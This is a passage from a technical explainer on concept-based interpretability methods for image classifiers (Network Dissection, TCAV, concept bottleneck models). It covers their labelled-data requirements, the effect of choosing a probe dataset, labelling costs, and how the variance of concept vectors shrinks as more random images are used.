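# Why concept-based explanations of neural networks need labelled data or retraining, and how fragile they are

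## What concept-based explanations are and what they need as input

A concept-based explanation describes what a neural network does in terms of concepts, which are properties that a person can name and recognise in an input, such as "striped" for a photograph of an animal or "bone spur" for an x-ray. The explanation may link a concept to one of the network's output classes (stripes raise the score for "zebra"), link it to a single unit inside the network, or mark the part of an input where the concept appears. Poeta, Ciravegna and colleagues (2023) draw these distinctions in their survey of the field, *Concept-based Explainable Artificial Intelligence*. The field has focused mostly on images, and 13 of the 16 methods they list for explaining already trained networks work on them.

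For each input, a neural network computes lists of numbers, and nothing in those lists marks one number as "striped" and another as "furry". To explain the network in words, someone has to supply the words from outside, by using examples that people have labelled, using labels that a second model produces, or training the network to predict the concepts in the first place. Each option requires extra work and makes the explanation depend on material other than the network itself.

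### From pixels to a class score

Suppose someone wants to know whether an image classifier uses stripes to recognise zebras. The classifier consists of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, combines them using weights (numbers that training has fixed) and passes a new list to the next layer. The first layer takes in pixel values, and the last produces one score for each class, such as "zebra". The class with the highest score is the prediction. The numbers a layer computes for a given input are that layer's activations, and each position in the list is a neuron, or unit. A layer with 512 units turns every photograph into 512 numbers or, equivalently, a point in a 512-dimensional space.

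We can split the network in two at one layer. Let a(x) be the activations that image x produces there, and let h be the part of the network above that layer, so that the zebra score is h(a(x)). The gradient of the score gives, for each input number, how fast the score rises when that number increases slightly and the others stay fixed. We can compute the gradient with respect to the pixels or the activations a(x), and the two choices lead to quite different explanations.

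### What a heatmap leaves open

The slopes of the score with respect to the pixels give a heatmap, or saliency map, in which the brightest pixels are those that would change the score most if altered. Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026), in *α-TCAV*, object that such maps show where the important region is but not which concept the network detected there. A bright patch on the zebra's flank could indicate stripes, but it fits "black and white", "short fur" and "barrel-shaped body" equally well. Each map also covers only one photograph, so anyone who wants to know about zebras in general has to look through many maps and guess what they have in common.

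Guesses based on saliency maps can be wrong. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) trained several networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, each with a written caption that was sometimes wrong. They then tested the networks on pictures without captions to find out whether each network had relied on the picture or the caption. Fifty people looked at saliency maps from these networks and rated how much each of the two mattered. They put the two in the right order 52% of the time, when chance would give 50%, and they were highly confident about as often when they were wrong as when they were right. The raters saw two kinds of saliency map and no concept scores, so the result is evidence against those maps but doesn't show how well people would have done with concepts.

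### Matching single neurons to labelled regions

One way to describe a neuron in words is to compare where it activates with regions that people have already labelled. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) does this with a probe dataset, a set of concept-labelled inputs that an analyst runs through a trained model to explain it. Its probe dataset, Broden, has pixel-level labels for most of its concepts.

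The analyst runs every probe image through the network and records, for each unit, a map of its activation at each position in the image. The analyst sets each unit's threshold at the level its activation exceeds at only 0.5% of all positions in the dataset, then enlarges each map to the size of its image, marks the area above the threshold, and compares that area with the labelled area for each concept. Agreement is measured by intersection over union (IoU), which is the number of pixels in both areas divided by the number in at least one of them, with both counts summed over the dataset. If a unit's marked area covers 300 pixels, the labelled stripes cover 500, and 200 pixels belong to both, the IoU is 200/600, or 0.33.

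Bau and colleagues count a unit as a detector for a concept if the IoU exceeds 0.04. This threshold is lenient, but they report that changing it affects the number of detectors while the ranking of networks remains stable. If a unit exceeds the threshold for several concepts, they keep the concept with the highest IoU.

All of this requires only forward passes, with no gradients or training, but it answers only half of the zebra question. Schnoor and colleagues distinguish between whether a network encodes a concept and whether it uses the concept for a prediction. A unit that responds to stripes is evidence that the network encodes them, but the later layers may not use that unit to compute the zebra score.

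### Testing a direction instead of a neuron

Kim and colleagues introduced testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV) to check whether a network uses a concept when it makes predictions. TCAV represents the concept as a direction in the space of activations, so the concept can be spread over many neurons. The following procedure tests whether a network uses stripes to recognise zebras.

1. Collect a set of images that show stripes and a set of random images.
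2. Run both sets through the network and record their activations at one chosen layer.
3. Fit a linear classifier that separates the striped activations from the random ones. Its boundary is a flat surface, and the vector v that stands at right angles to this surface and points to the striped side is the concept activation vector (CAV).
4. For each zebra image x, compute the sensitivity S(x) = ∇h(a(x)) · v. Here ∇h(a(x)) is the gradient of the zebra score with respect to the activations, and the dot means: multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the products.
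5. Report the share of zebra images for which S(x) is above 0. This share is the TCAV score.

S(x) is how fast the zebra score changes as the activations move slightly in the "more striped" direction. A TCAV score near 1 means this move raises the zebra score for nearly every zebra image, a score near 0 means it rarely does, and one near 0.5 means it has no consistent effect.

The labels take little work to collect here. For the class "dumbbell", Kim and colleagues collected 30 pictures per concept from an image search engine and found that "arms" mattered more than the other concepts they tried. In two widely used image networks, GoogLeNet and Inception V3, they found "striped" important for zebras, "red" for fire engines and, more troublingly, "female" for aprons. None of these concepts was a class the networks had learned to predict. Kim and colleagues also warn that even randomly chosen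 images yield a CAV, so they refit each CAV many times, typically 500, against fresh random images and keep only concepts whose scores differ reliably from 0.5.

A toy case with two neurons shows the arithmetic. Two striped images have the activations (3, 2) and (2, 3), and two random images have (1, 0) and (0, 1). The boundary with the widest gap on either side is the line a₁ + a₂ = 3, so the CAV, scaled to length 1, is v = (0.71, 0.71). Let the upper part of the network compute the zebra score as h = 2a₁ − a₂²/2. The gradient is then (2, −a₂), and five zebra images give these sensitivities:

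| Zebra image | Activations | Gradient | S(x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (4, 1) | (2, −1) | 0.71 |
| B | (3, 0.5) | (2, −0.5) | 1.06 |
| C | (5, 1.5) | (2, −1.5) | 0.35 |
| D | (2, 1.9) | (2, −1.9) | 0.07 |
| E | (4, 3) | (2, −3) | −0.71 |

Four of the five values are positive, so the TCAV score is 0.8. Image D counts as much as image B, although its sensitivity is fifteen times smaller. Schnoor and colleagues criticise the score for ignoring the size of the sensitivities and jumping when one crosses zero. If v turns by two degrees towards the second neuron, D's sensitivity changes sign and the score drops to 0.6.

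### Building the concepts into the model

One can also build a network that has to predict stripes before it predicts a class, rather than search a finished network for stripes. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) write such a network, called a concept bottleneck model (CBM), as f(g(x)). The function g maps the image x to a short list of concept scores c, and f maps c to the class y without any other access to the image. To turn an ordinary network into a CBM, they resize one layer so that it has one unit per concept, and add a penalty for wrong concept predictions to the training objective. Training therefore requires concept labels and a class label for every image, but the trained model needs only the image.

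A zebra CBM might give a photograph 0.9 for "striped", 0.8 for "hooved" and 0.7 for "has a mane", and compute the class scores from these numbers alone. If f is a simple weighted sum, users can read the weight on "striped" directly from the model. They can also intervene by correcting a predicted concept by hand and letting the model recompute its answer. If the photograph shows a brown horse behind a fence, the user can set "striped" to 0 and see how the zebra score changes.

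Such a correction changes only a number inside the model, and Koh and colleagues expect it to be meaningful only if the predicted concepts match the true ones. A unit named "striped" explains little if it predicts stripes badly. Concept scores can also contain information about the class beyond what their names mean, a fault known as information leakage.

Concept bottleneck models (CBMs) need far more labels than TCAV. Koh and colleagues trained theirs on data from 36,369 knee x-rays with 10 clinical concepts each and 11,788 bird photographs with 112 attributes each. A CBM is also a new model, so if it relies on stripes to recognize zebras, that is no evidence that an existing classifier does too, even if both classify zebras equally well.

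### Why the network cannot supply the names

*On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (Wenkmann and Garreau, 2025) explains that TCAV needs a classifier trained on labelled examples because one usually cannot tell directly from the raw activations whether a concept is present.

Bau and colleagues trained AlexNet, an early image network, to recognise scenes, then randomly rotated the space of activations of the 256 units in its last convolutional layer. The layers above can undo the rotation, so the rotated network can compute exactly the same outputs as before. Yet the number of distinct concepts that matched at least one unit fell by 80%. Bau and colleagues conclude that the original neurons are special and that their match with concepts is a real product of training, which seems right. But the experiment also means that no amount of input and output data can show which axes correspond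 to nameable concepts. Finding those axes requires comparing the network's internal activations with labelled data.

The procedure can only return concepts labelled in Broden, however well a unit tracks some other concept. For one AlexNet unit, it returned "crosswalk" where a human annotator had written "horizontal lines". People with different expertise would presumably disagree about which is the better explanation, and the unit's activations are not enough to settle the question.

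Even with the right labels, a few examples don't determine a single direction. In the toy case above, every direction within about 63 degrees of v, on either side, separates the two striped images from the two random ones without error. These directions include (1, 0), which is the first neuron alone, and (0, 1), which is the second neuron alone. With (1, 0), all five zebra images have S(x) = 2 and the TCAV score is 1. With (0, 1), all five sensitivities are negative and the score is 0. The same four labelled images are therefore compatible with the claims that stripes always help, mostly help and never help. The widest-gap rule selects one direction, but the rule comes from classifier fitting, not from the network.

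Real layers have far more than two dimensions, which makes it easier to separate arbitrary groups of examples. A flat boundary can split 60 points in general position into any two groups if the space has at least 59 dimensions. Random images therefore still produce a CAV, and perfect separation on a small set of examples proves little. Images held back from the fitting give a fairer test.

The concept vector also depends on the fitting method. Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) point out in *Navigating Neural Space* that a classifier's weights separate the two sets, so they also respond to signals unrelated to the concept. In two-dimensional simulations with a known concept direction, rotating the unrelated noise moved the classifier's direction away from the true one, while the difference between the two sets' average activations stayed aligned with it. *Concept Embedding Analysis*, a 2022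 review, shows that two standard ways of modelling a single shape concept produce different vectors. A linear classifier gives the normal of its boundary, while a clustering model gives the centre of a cluster.

### What each procedure requires

Poeta and colleagues suggest that prospective users first ask whether they may change the model and whether labelled concepts exist. The three procedures described so far cover only some combinations of answers, and two further families of methods cover most of the rest.

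A post-hoc CBM adds a concept layer to a model that is already trained. In *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022) leave the model's weights unchanged, fit one CAV per concept from 50 pairs of images, and train a new classifier on the resulting concept scores. Where labelled images are lacking, they get the concept directions from text using a vision-language model, which is trained on images and text and can score how well a phrase fits an image. Such a model can also produce surrogate labels for images, in place of labels from people.

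A concept layer is faithful if its outputs match the true presence of the named concepts in the inputs of interest. *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) defines a faithful layer more precisely as one with the smallest expected error on the concepts across the inputs of the actual task. By this definition, a layer can support good class predictions without being faithful. The paper names covariate shift and systematic error in surrogate labels as the two main threats to faithfulness. Under covariate shift, the inputs used for fitting differ from those used later, while the meaning of the labels stays the same.

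In unsupervised discovery, the analyst first looks for recurring patterns in the activations and only then asks what they depict. Automatic Concept-based Explanations (ACE), which Poeta and colleagues describe, cuts the images of one class into segments and clusters the segments by their activations. *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025) mentions matrix factorisation, with labels added afterwards, as another way to obtain concept directions. Sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained without labels to rewrite activations as a few active features from a large set, are also an unsupervised method. With all of these methods, people still have to name the patterns. Sinha and Zhang (2025) make a similar point in *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* about models that learn concepts without labels, which they say users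 must interpret themselves.

All five approaches need more than the model's outputs, so a customer who can only send images to a zebra classifier and see its predictions cannot use any of them. Poeta and colleagues also describe a method that works from outputs, the Causal Concept Effect, which compares the predictions for an image with and without the concept. This method requires a way to produce such pairs of images, either in a controlled setting or with a second, generative model.

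| Procedure | Concept labels | Access to the model | New training | Is the explained model the original one? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network Dissection | Labelled image regions for every concept in the probe dataset | Activations | None | Yes |
| TCAV | Example images for each concept, sometimes as few as 30, plus random images | Activations and gradients | A small linear classifier for each concept and layer, refitted for each random set | Yes |
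| CBM | A label for every concept on the training images | Weights and the training process | The concept predictor and the class predictor | No, it is a new model |
| Post-hoc CBM | Example images for each concept, or phrases for a vision-language model | Activations; the weights stay frozen | Concept directions (unless they come from text) and a new classifier | In part: the original layers remain, but a new classifier gives the answer |
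| Unsupervised discovery | None for finding patterns; people or a second model name them afterwards | Activations, and gradients if the analyst wants to measure influence on a class | A clustering, a factorisation or a sparse autoencoder | Yes, when the analyst applies it to a frozen model |

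## Choosing the labelled dataset and the concepts

The photographs used to train a zebra classifier usually have only class labels, so an analyst who needs concept labels has to find another dataset that has them or make one. Most analysts use an existing dataset, and Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) remark in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* that the availability of concept labels has almost entirely dictated the choice of probe dataset. Most work on images uses Broden, which covers everyday scenes and objects, or CUB, which covers birds.

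### What Broden contains

Bau and colleagues assembled Broden, which covers 1,197 concepts, from four image collections. ADE20k supplies labels for scenes, objects and parts of objects, Pascal for objects and parts, OpenSurfaces for materials, and the Describable Textures Dataset for textures. They merged synonyms and dropped distinctions of position, so that every label is an ordinary English word. One pixel can have several labels. For example, a black pixel on a cat's left front leg counts as "cat", "leg" and "black".

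The number of images per label varies widely. A colour label has 59,250 images on average, because every pixel in the dataset has one of eleven colour names. The averages are 1,703 for a material, 854 for a part, 491 for an object, 140 for a texture and 38 for a scene. Bau and colleagues include any label with at least 10 images. An analyst who sets aside 40% of the images for tuning and testing, as Ramaswamy and colleagues do, has six left to fit each of the rarest concepts.

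### How the bird labels came about

CUB, short for Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011, holds 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. In *The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset*, Wah, Branson and colleagues took a list of attributes from an online bird identification tool and used them to ask crowdworkers 28 questions about each photograph. For example, crowdworkers chose the colour of the belly from 15 options. The answers give 312 yes-or-no attributes per photograph, or about 3.7 million labels in total. Most later work uses only 112 of the attributes, which still makes about 1.3 million labels.

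The figure of 1.3 million labels overstates how much people observed, because all photographs of a species share one list of attributes. According to Koh and colleagues, a single crowdworker with no expertise in birds supplied each original annotation, and workers disagreed about similar options, such as whether a belly is red or rufous (a reddish brown). Koh and colleagues therefore gave every photograph the majority label for its species. If more than half of the crow photographs are labelled "black wings", every crow photograph gets that label. They then kept only the attributes that at least 10 species have under this rule, which cut the number from 312 to 112. The labels therefore reduce to a table with 200 rows, one per species, and 112 columns, or 22,400 separate entries.

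The table describes species, and a photograph may not show what is typical of its species. Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, compared the table with the original answers for each photograph and found agreement on about 82% of image-concept pairs. Careless answers explain little of the gap, since agreement rises only to 84% among the answers that workers marked as definite. Sometimes the tail is out of view but its concept is still marked "present" in the table, and sometimes males and females differ and the vote leaves out the less common plumage. The original answers have faults too, since some workers described a bird's belly when only its head was visible.

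The choice between the two sets of labels affects how much the concepts reveal about the species. Opsahl and Antun (2024) report in *Achieving Data Efficient Neural Networks with Hybrid Concept-based Models* that a simple classifier given the true labels from the species table identifies every species without error. With the original answers, the best classifier that Saralajew and colleagues trained reaches 37.5%. A more immediate drawback of the species table, for an analyst who wants a CAV for "red belly", is that some of the positive examples will show no belly. *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023) defends the vote by arguing that the raw labels are too noisy to use, but warns that the vote can make a model less fair. Wrong labels also harm models that learn their concepts from them.

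### One network explained with two datasets

Ramaswamy and colleagues tested how much the choice of probe dataset matters by holding everything else fixed. They used three methods to explain the same scene classifier, a ResNet18 (a small image network) trained on the 365 scene categories of Places365. They applied each method twice, once with the 19,733 images of ADE20k and once with the 10,103 images of Pascal, both of which are parts of Broden.

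The simplest method fits a weighted sum of the concept labels to the network's predictions, with a penalty that favours short lists. These are the concepts with the largest weights for five of the ten scenes they show:

| Scene | With ADE20k | With Pascal |
|---|---|---|
| Hockey arena | grandstand, goal, ice rink, scoreboard | plaything, road |
| Cornfield | field, plant, sky, streetlight | tyre, sky, dog, water, signboard |
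| Legislative chamber | seat, chair, pedestal, flag, witness stand | microphone, book, paper |
| Bedroom | bed, cup, tapestry, lamp, blind | bed, frame, wood, sofa, bedclothes |
| Tree farm | tree, hedge, land, path, pole | tree, tent, sheep, mountain, rock |

A reader of the first column would conclude that the network recognises hockey arenas sensibly, while a reader of the second would suspect a fault in the same network.

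Next they ran Network Dissection on the layer just before the output, where 123 neurons passed the threshold of 0.04 with both datasets. The main text reports that 60 of these neurons got very different labels from the two datasets, while the supplement lists 69. Neuron 239, for example, is labelled "pool table" with ADE20k and "horse" with Pascal.

For TCAV, they fitted two CAVs for each of 32 concepts, one on ADE20k and one on Pascal, and measured the cosine similarity between the two, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. The average was 0.087 in their table and 0.078 in their text, probably because the 32 published values have a mean of 0.087 and a median of 0.078. Yet each vector detected its concept well in its own dataset, with a mean AUC of 92% for ADE20k and 88% for Pascal. AUC is the chance that a random image with the concept scores higher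 than a random image without it.

Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that the results differ because the two datasets contain different things. Dogs appear in 12.0% of Pascal images but only 0.5% of ADE20k images, which may explain the link between dogs and the cornfield. Their second example is less convincing, because chairs appear almost as often in Pascal images (13.5%) as in ADE20k images (16.7%), yet the two "chair" vectors have a cosine similarity of only 0.034. How the images look probably matters too, not just how often each concept appears. Pascal's bedroom images tend to be close views of a person or an animal asleep on a bed, whereas ADE20k's show the whole room.

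### Do the two sets of explanations really disagree?

The low cosine similarity doesn't establish that the TCAV scores differ, because two CAVs at right angles can give the same score or completely different ones. In the two-neuron example from the previous section, the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) gave TCAV scores of 1 and 0. If the upper part of the network instead computes h = 2a₁ + a₂, the gradient is (2, 1) for every image, so both sensitivities are positive and both directions give a TCAV score of 1.

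Two vectors with a low similarity are not guaranteed to give S(x) the same sign. A cosine of 0.087 corresponds to an angle of 85 degrees. At that angle, the signs are certain to match only if the gradient lies within 5 degrees of one of the vectors or of its opposite, which is unlikely in a layer with hundreds of dimensions.

Low similarity can also be harmless. If two neurons always fire together, a classifier can put its weight on either of them and detect the concept equally well, so two datasets may yield perpendicular vectors that give each real image the same score. Applying the ADE20k "chair" vector to Pascal images would show whether this has happened, and comparing the TCAV scores for the same scene would show whether the explanations conflict. Ramaswamy and colleagues compared the vectors themselves, so their result shows that the CAV depends on the dataset, but not how often the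 conclusion drawn from it changes as well.

The neuron labels are more direct evidence, though the count of 60 or 69 is probably higher than the number of real conflicts. Neurons 172 and 173 are labelled "car" with ADE20k and "bus" with Pascal, and may respond to vehicles in general. Other disagreements arise because only the best label is kept, even when two labels nearly tie. On ADE20k, neuron 383 matches "bed" with an IoU of 0.069 and "curtain" with 0.064, while on Pascal "curtain" is the best match.

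Ramaswamy and colleagues checked whether the affected neurons respond to several concepts at once, and found that only 7 of the 69 pass the threshold for both labels. But some objects have different names in the two datasets. ADE20k has "autobus", "plane" and "railroad train" where Pascal has "bus", "airplane" and "train". For 27 of the 69 neurons, the Pascal label is "bus", "airplane", "train", "TV monitor" or "potted plant", and in all 27 cases that label has an IoU of exactly 0.0 on ADE20k. The most likely reason is that ADE20k has no label of that name, in which case the check could not have found a second concept for those neurons.

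Some conflicts remain even so. Neuron 257 is labelled "bus" using Pascal, with an IoU of 0.279, which is high for this method, but "tent" using ADE20k, with an IoU of 0.042. ADE20k also has a "bus" label, which would have been chosen if its IoU had been above 0.042. So the neuron matches buses closely in Pascal's photographs and hardly at all in ADE20k's. Together with the lists for whole scenes, cases like this are enough to support the main claim of Ramaswamy and colleagues, that an explanation holds only for images like those in the probe dataset. Some of the variation may also come from the random draw of images within a dataset, which is a separate problem.

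### Picking a probe dataset

They advise choosing a probe dataset whose images resemble the network's training images. This is sensible if the network is still used on such images. But if a zebra classifier was trained on tourist photographs and now sorts night pictures from automatic cameras, their finding suggests that the probe images should resemble the night pictures, because the predictions on those pictures are the ones that need explaining.

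Ramaswamy and colleagues also measure the mismatch. They run the network on the probe images and record its predictions, then replace its last layer with a new one trained on the probe images to reproduce those predictions from the same features. The new layer matched the original predictions 63.7% of the time on Pascal and 75.7% on ADE20k. The same test on a concept bottleneck model gave 89.3% on CUB, where the probe images come from the same source as the training images.

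They treat these figures as a strict upper bound on how much of the network a concept explanation can capture. This seems too strong. People supplied the concept labels, so the labels may carry information that the features lack. Pascal also has only about 28 images for each of the 365 scenes, which would limit the accuracy of any new classifier trained on it. The test is still useful as a rough comparison between candidate datasets, and because it needs no concept labels, an analyst can run it before paying for any labelling.

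A suitable dataset also has to contain enough examples of each concept. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, work out how many are enough when AUC measures the match between a neuron and a concept. With n probe images, of which a share ρ shows the concept, the measured AUC lies within

√( ln(2/δ) / (2ρ(1 − ρ)n) )

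of the true one with probability at least 1 − δ. The term ρ(1 − ρ) shrinks as the concept gets rarer, so rare concepts need far more images.

Estimating the AUC for "dog" to within 0.05 with 95% confidence would take about 7,000 images from Pascal, which has 10,103. It would take about 148,000 from ADE20k, where only 0.5% of the images contain dogs, and that is more than seven times as many as the dataset has. These are worst-case guarantees, and typical errors will be smaller. The formula also covers only one concept. Searching for the best match among all 1,197 concepts in Broden with the same overall confidence takes about 2.9 times as many images. The formula assumes that the probe images are a random sample of the inputs of interest, so a larger dataset of the wrong kind of photograph does not help.

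### Concepts that are harder to learn than the classes

Explaining "bedroom" by "bed" assumes that the network detects beds and uses them to recognise bedrooms. Ramaswamy and colleagues argue that this is implausible if beds are harder to detect than bedrooms. They therefore trained a linear classifier for each concept on the features of a ResNet18 trained on ImageNet, a large collection of object photographs. They then compared the performance of these classifiers with that of models trained to predict the classes.

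They measure performance by average precision. They rank all images by their score for a concept and, at each image that truly shows the concept, calculate the share of images up to that point that show it. Average precision is the mean of these shares. Common concepts get higher scores simply because they are common, so they normalise the measure by computing precision as if every concept appeared as often as a single class, in 1 of 365 images for scenes and 1 of 200 for birds.

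The median Broden concept scored 7.6%, against 37.5% for the median Places365 scene. The median CUB concept scored 2.3%, against 65.9% for the median bird species. Explanations also use concepts that are hard to learn. Ramaswamy and colleagues examined the five concepts that another method, Interpretable Basis Decomposition, ranks as most important for each of ten scenes. Every scene had at least one concept that was harder to learn than the scene itself. For "bathroom", at 43.3%, all five were harder, from "toilet" at 39.9% down to "screen door" at 9.6%. For "water park", three of the five were easier than the scene, including "roller coaster" at 73.0%.

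Low figures such as 7.6% are due in large part to the normalisation, not only to poor detectors. Suppose a detector finds 80% of the images with a concept and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. If one image in six shows the concept, about 76% of the images it flags are correct. If one image in 365 shows it, only about 4% are. The comparison between concepts and classes is still fair in this respect, because the same normalisation applies to both.

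It is less fair on others. Places365 offers over 4,000 training images per scene, while the average object in Broden has 491. The scene classifier was also trained only to make scenes easy to tell apart, not to separate concepts. Some of the difficulty also comes from the labels. Saralajew and colleagues trained the same kind of concept bottleneck model on the same bird photographs and the same 112 concepts with both sets of labels. The AUC for the concepts was 89% with the species table, where recognising the species is enough to get every concept right, and 64% with the answers for individual photographs. Caltech, which hosts CUB, also warns that some of the CUB images are in ImageNet, so a network trained on ImageNet may already have been trained on some of the test images.

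Ramaswamy and colleagues call learnability necessary but not sufficient for a correct explanation. But a class can be easier to predict than any of the concepts behind it. Suppose a network recognises bathrooms by a majority vote of five independent detectors, each for a different fitting and each right 70% of the time. The network will be right 84% of the time. An explanation that names the five fittings would be correct, even though each fitting is harder to detect than the bathroom.

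A further question is whether features from one network can show what another network lacks. The bedroom classifier learned from Places365, and the concept test used ImageNet features. Ramaswamy and colleagues add in a footnote that features from a Places365 model gave no significantly different result, which answers the objection for that case. It does not hold in general. *Vocabulary Aligned Explanations for Computer Vision Models* (2026) reports how well several newer networks support the learning of synthetic concepts. With 100 positive and 100 negative training examples per concept, eight of these concepts gave the following test accuracies:

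| Network | Lowest | Mean | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXtV2-L | 82.5% | 89.7% | 97.0% |
| ViT-B/16, DINO training | 80.0% | 88.7% | 96.5% |
| ViT-B/16, SigLIP 2 training | 68.0% | 81.9% | 96.5% |
| ViT-B/16, MAE training | 58.0% | 70.2% | 91.0% |
| ResNet-152 | 59.0% | 67.0% | 72.5% |
| ConvNeXtV2-L, FCMAE training only | 49.0% | 53.9% | 61.5% |

The three ViT-B/16 networks in the table have the same design but different training, and their means range from 70% to 89%. The gap between the two ConvNeXt networks is even wider. FCMAE trains a network to fill in hidden parts of images without class labels, and after that training alone, most of the concepts are close to chance. At least two of the other networks represent the concepts tested here, so results from ResNet-152 features alone would not justify concluding that no image network does.

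Even if a linear classifier fails to detect a concept from the explained network's own features at one layer, the network may still represent that concept in an earlier layer, or in a way that no single direction captures. But the failure is a good reason to leave the concept out of a TCAV explanation at that layer, because a vector that cannot detect beds in new images should not be labelled "bed". In practice, the advice from Ramaswamy and colleagues therefore means testing every concept on held-out images, using activations from the network and layer being explained, and dropping those that do badly.

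### How many concepts people can use

Network Dissection searches all 1,197 Broden concepts, Interpretable Basis Decomposition uses 660, and the usual bird model has 112. To find out how many concepts people can handle, Ramaswamy and colleagues recruited 125 participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each participant saw photographs with a list of 8, 16 or 32 concepts and ticked the ones present. The screen then added up the weights of the ticked concepts for four possible scenes, and the participant guessed which scene the network had predicted. A comparison group saw ten example photographs for each scene instead of concepts.

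| Explanation | Concepts recognised, of those present | Correct guesses | Median time per photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 64.8% | 17.4 s |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 63.2% | 27.5 s |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 63.6% | 46.2 s |
| Example photographs | – | 60.0% | 11.6 s |

Longer lists made people slower and less thorough, but the accuracy of their guesses stayed near 64%. That is well above the 25% expected from chance, but barely better than the accuracy of people who had seen only examples. The groups were small, with 50 people for the 32-concept lists and 25 for each of the others, and results varied widely. If the published spreads measure variation between participants, the fall from 71.7% to 56.8% is a little over twice its standard error, while the lead of 8-concept lists over examples alone could easily be due to chance.

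The setup also favoured concept-based explanations. Ramaswamy and colleagues showed only photographs for which the weighted sum agrees with the network when the concept labels are right, so anyone who ticked every box correctly would have seen the answer on the screen. The errors came from people failing to see the concepts in the photographs.

Participants then chose how many concepts they would like, knowing that longer explanations match more of the network's predictions. Of these participants, 28% chose 8 concepts, 33% chose 16, 21% chose 32 and 6% chose 64. Ramaswamy and colleagues therefore recommend using fewer than 32. This recommendation reflects preference more than a measured limit, since nobody had to recognise more than 32 concepts and accuracy did not drop at 32. Ramaswamy and colleagues expect that developers looking for faults might accept longer lists than these participants,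 who mostly knew little about machine learning. An explanation can also draw on a large vocabulary but show only the few concepts that matter most for a given prediction.

### When no labelled dataset exists

Broden can't be used to explain a network that reads x-rays, and few fields have a labelled collection of their own. Koh and colleagues used knee x-rays from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a medical study. Opsahl and Antun point out that researchers must apply for access, that the processed version is not directly available, and that the processing took several terabytes of memory and hundreds of processor cores. Opsahl and Antun instead built a synthetic dataset of coloured shapes, in which every concept label is correct by construction. This dataset is useful for comparing methods, but it can't be used to explain a medical model.

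A hospital team therefore has to produce labels itself, and the number depends on the method. A concept bottleneck model trained on the 36,369 knee x-rays, with 10 concepts each, needs 363,690 labels. TCAV needs 1,000 for the same 10 concepts, with 50 positive and 50 negative examples each. But someone also has to find the positive examples. If a sign appears in 1% of x-rays, that means looking through about 5,000 to find 50.

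Participants in the human study spent 1.4 to 2.2 seconds per concept, including the time to guess the scene. At that pace, one pass over the 1.3 million bird labels would take roughly 530 to 800 hours and cost $6,400 to $9,600 at the $12 an hour that Ramaswamy and colleagues paid. Participants working at this speed missed 28% to 43% of the concepts present, so one pass is unlikely to be enough. For the positions of body parts in CUB, Wah and colleagues used five workers per photograph and took the median. Using five workers for the attributes as well would multiply the cost by five. Broader collections cost even more. *COCO Attributes*, which covers everyday objects, bases its cost estimate on about 200 attributes and 180,000 objects, or 36 million labels.

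Filling in one table for all classes, as was in effect done for the birds, takes much less work than labelling each image. It suits birds better than patients, because two crows nearly always have the same wing colour, while two people with the same diagnosis often show different signs. X-rays therefore have to be labelled individually, and only radiologists can do it. At the crowdworkers' speed, one radiologist would need about 150 to 220 hours for the 363,690 knee labels, though judging a bone spur presumably takes longer than recognising an object such as a sofa.

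## Fitting a concept direction and checking that it repeats

TCAV compares labelled examples of a concept, which take a lot of work to produce, with random images, which are easy to get because any unlabelled collection will do. The random images also introduce error, because a new draw of them gives a new CAV even if the model, the concept images and the class stay the same. Wenkmann and Garreau warn that an analyst may get a TCAV score of 0.7 in one run and conclude that a concept helps a class, then get 0.5 in the next and conclude that it has no consistent effect.

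The two-neuron example from the first section shows how this happens. The average activations of its two striped images are (2.5, 2.5). Suppose half of the random images have the activations (1, 0) and the other half (0, 1). The analyst uses the difference-of-means method, which subtracts the average random activations from the average concept activations. If the analyst draws one random image of each kind, the direction is (2, 2) and the TCAV score for the five zebra images is 0.8, as before. Drawing two (1, 0) images gives the direction (1.5, 2.5) and a score of 0.4, while drawing two (0, 1) images gives (2.5, 1.5) and a score of 1.

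### How quickly the direction settles

Larger draws make such accidents rarer. The concept images are fixed, so when the CAV is a difference of means, only the average of the N random activations changes between runs. The variance of an average of N independent draws is the variance of one draw divided by N. So if T is the variance of one random image's activations, summed over all neurons, the variance of the CAV, summed in the same way, is T/N. In the example, T is 0.5, so the variance is 0.25 with two random images and 0.0025 with 200.

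The argument is harder for logistic regression, a linear classifier that turns a weighted sum of the activations into a probability that the image shows the concept. Every example influences every weight, so the result is not a simple average. Wenkmann and Garreau prove that the variance still falls as 1/N when the number of concept examples stays fixed and N grows. They make four assumptions:

- The random examples surround the average concept example. In every direction from that average, a non-negligible share of the random examples lies some distance away.
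- The classifier's constant term falls at the rate that offsets the growing surplus of random examples.
- The CAV approaches one fixed vector as N grows.
- Very large activations are rare enough. Activations with an upper limit on their size always meet this condition.

Let v(N) be the CAV fitted with N random examples and v(∞) the vector it approaches as N grows. By the theorem, √N · (v(N) − v(∞)) approaches a normal distribution with mean zero and a fixed covariance matrix. The typical gap therefore shrinks like 1/√N, and its variance shrinks like 1/N under a further technical condition that excludes rare but enormous gaps. Using ten times as many random examples cuts the variance to a tenth and the typical deviation to about a third. The sensitivity S(x) is a weighted sum of the CAV's entries, so its variance falls at the same rate.

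The theorem relies heavily on its third assumption, that the CAV does settle, and gives only the speed at which it settles. Wenkmann and Garreau checked the assumptions on data, and their experiments are a further test.

### The experiments and the choice of estimator

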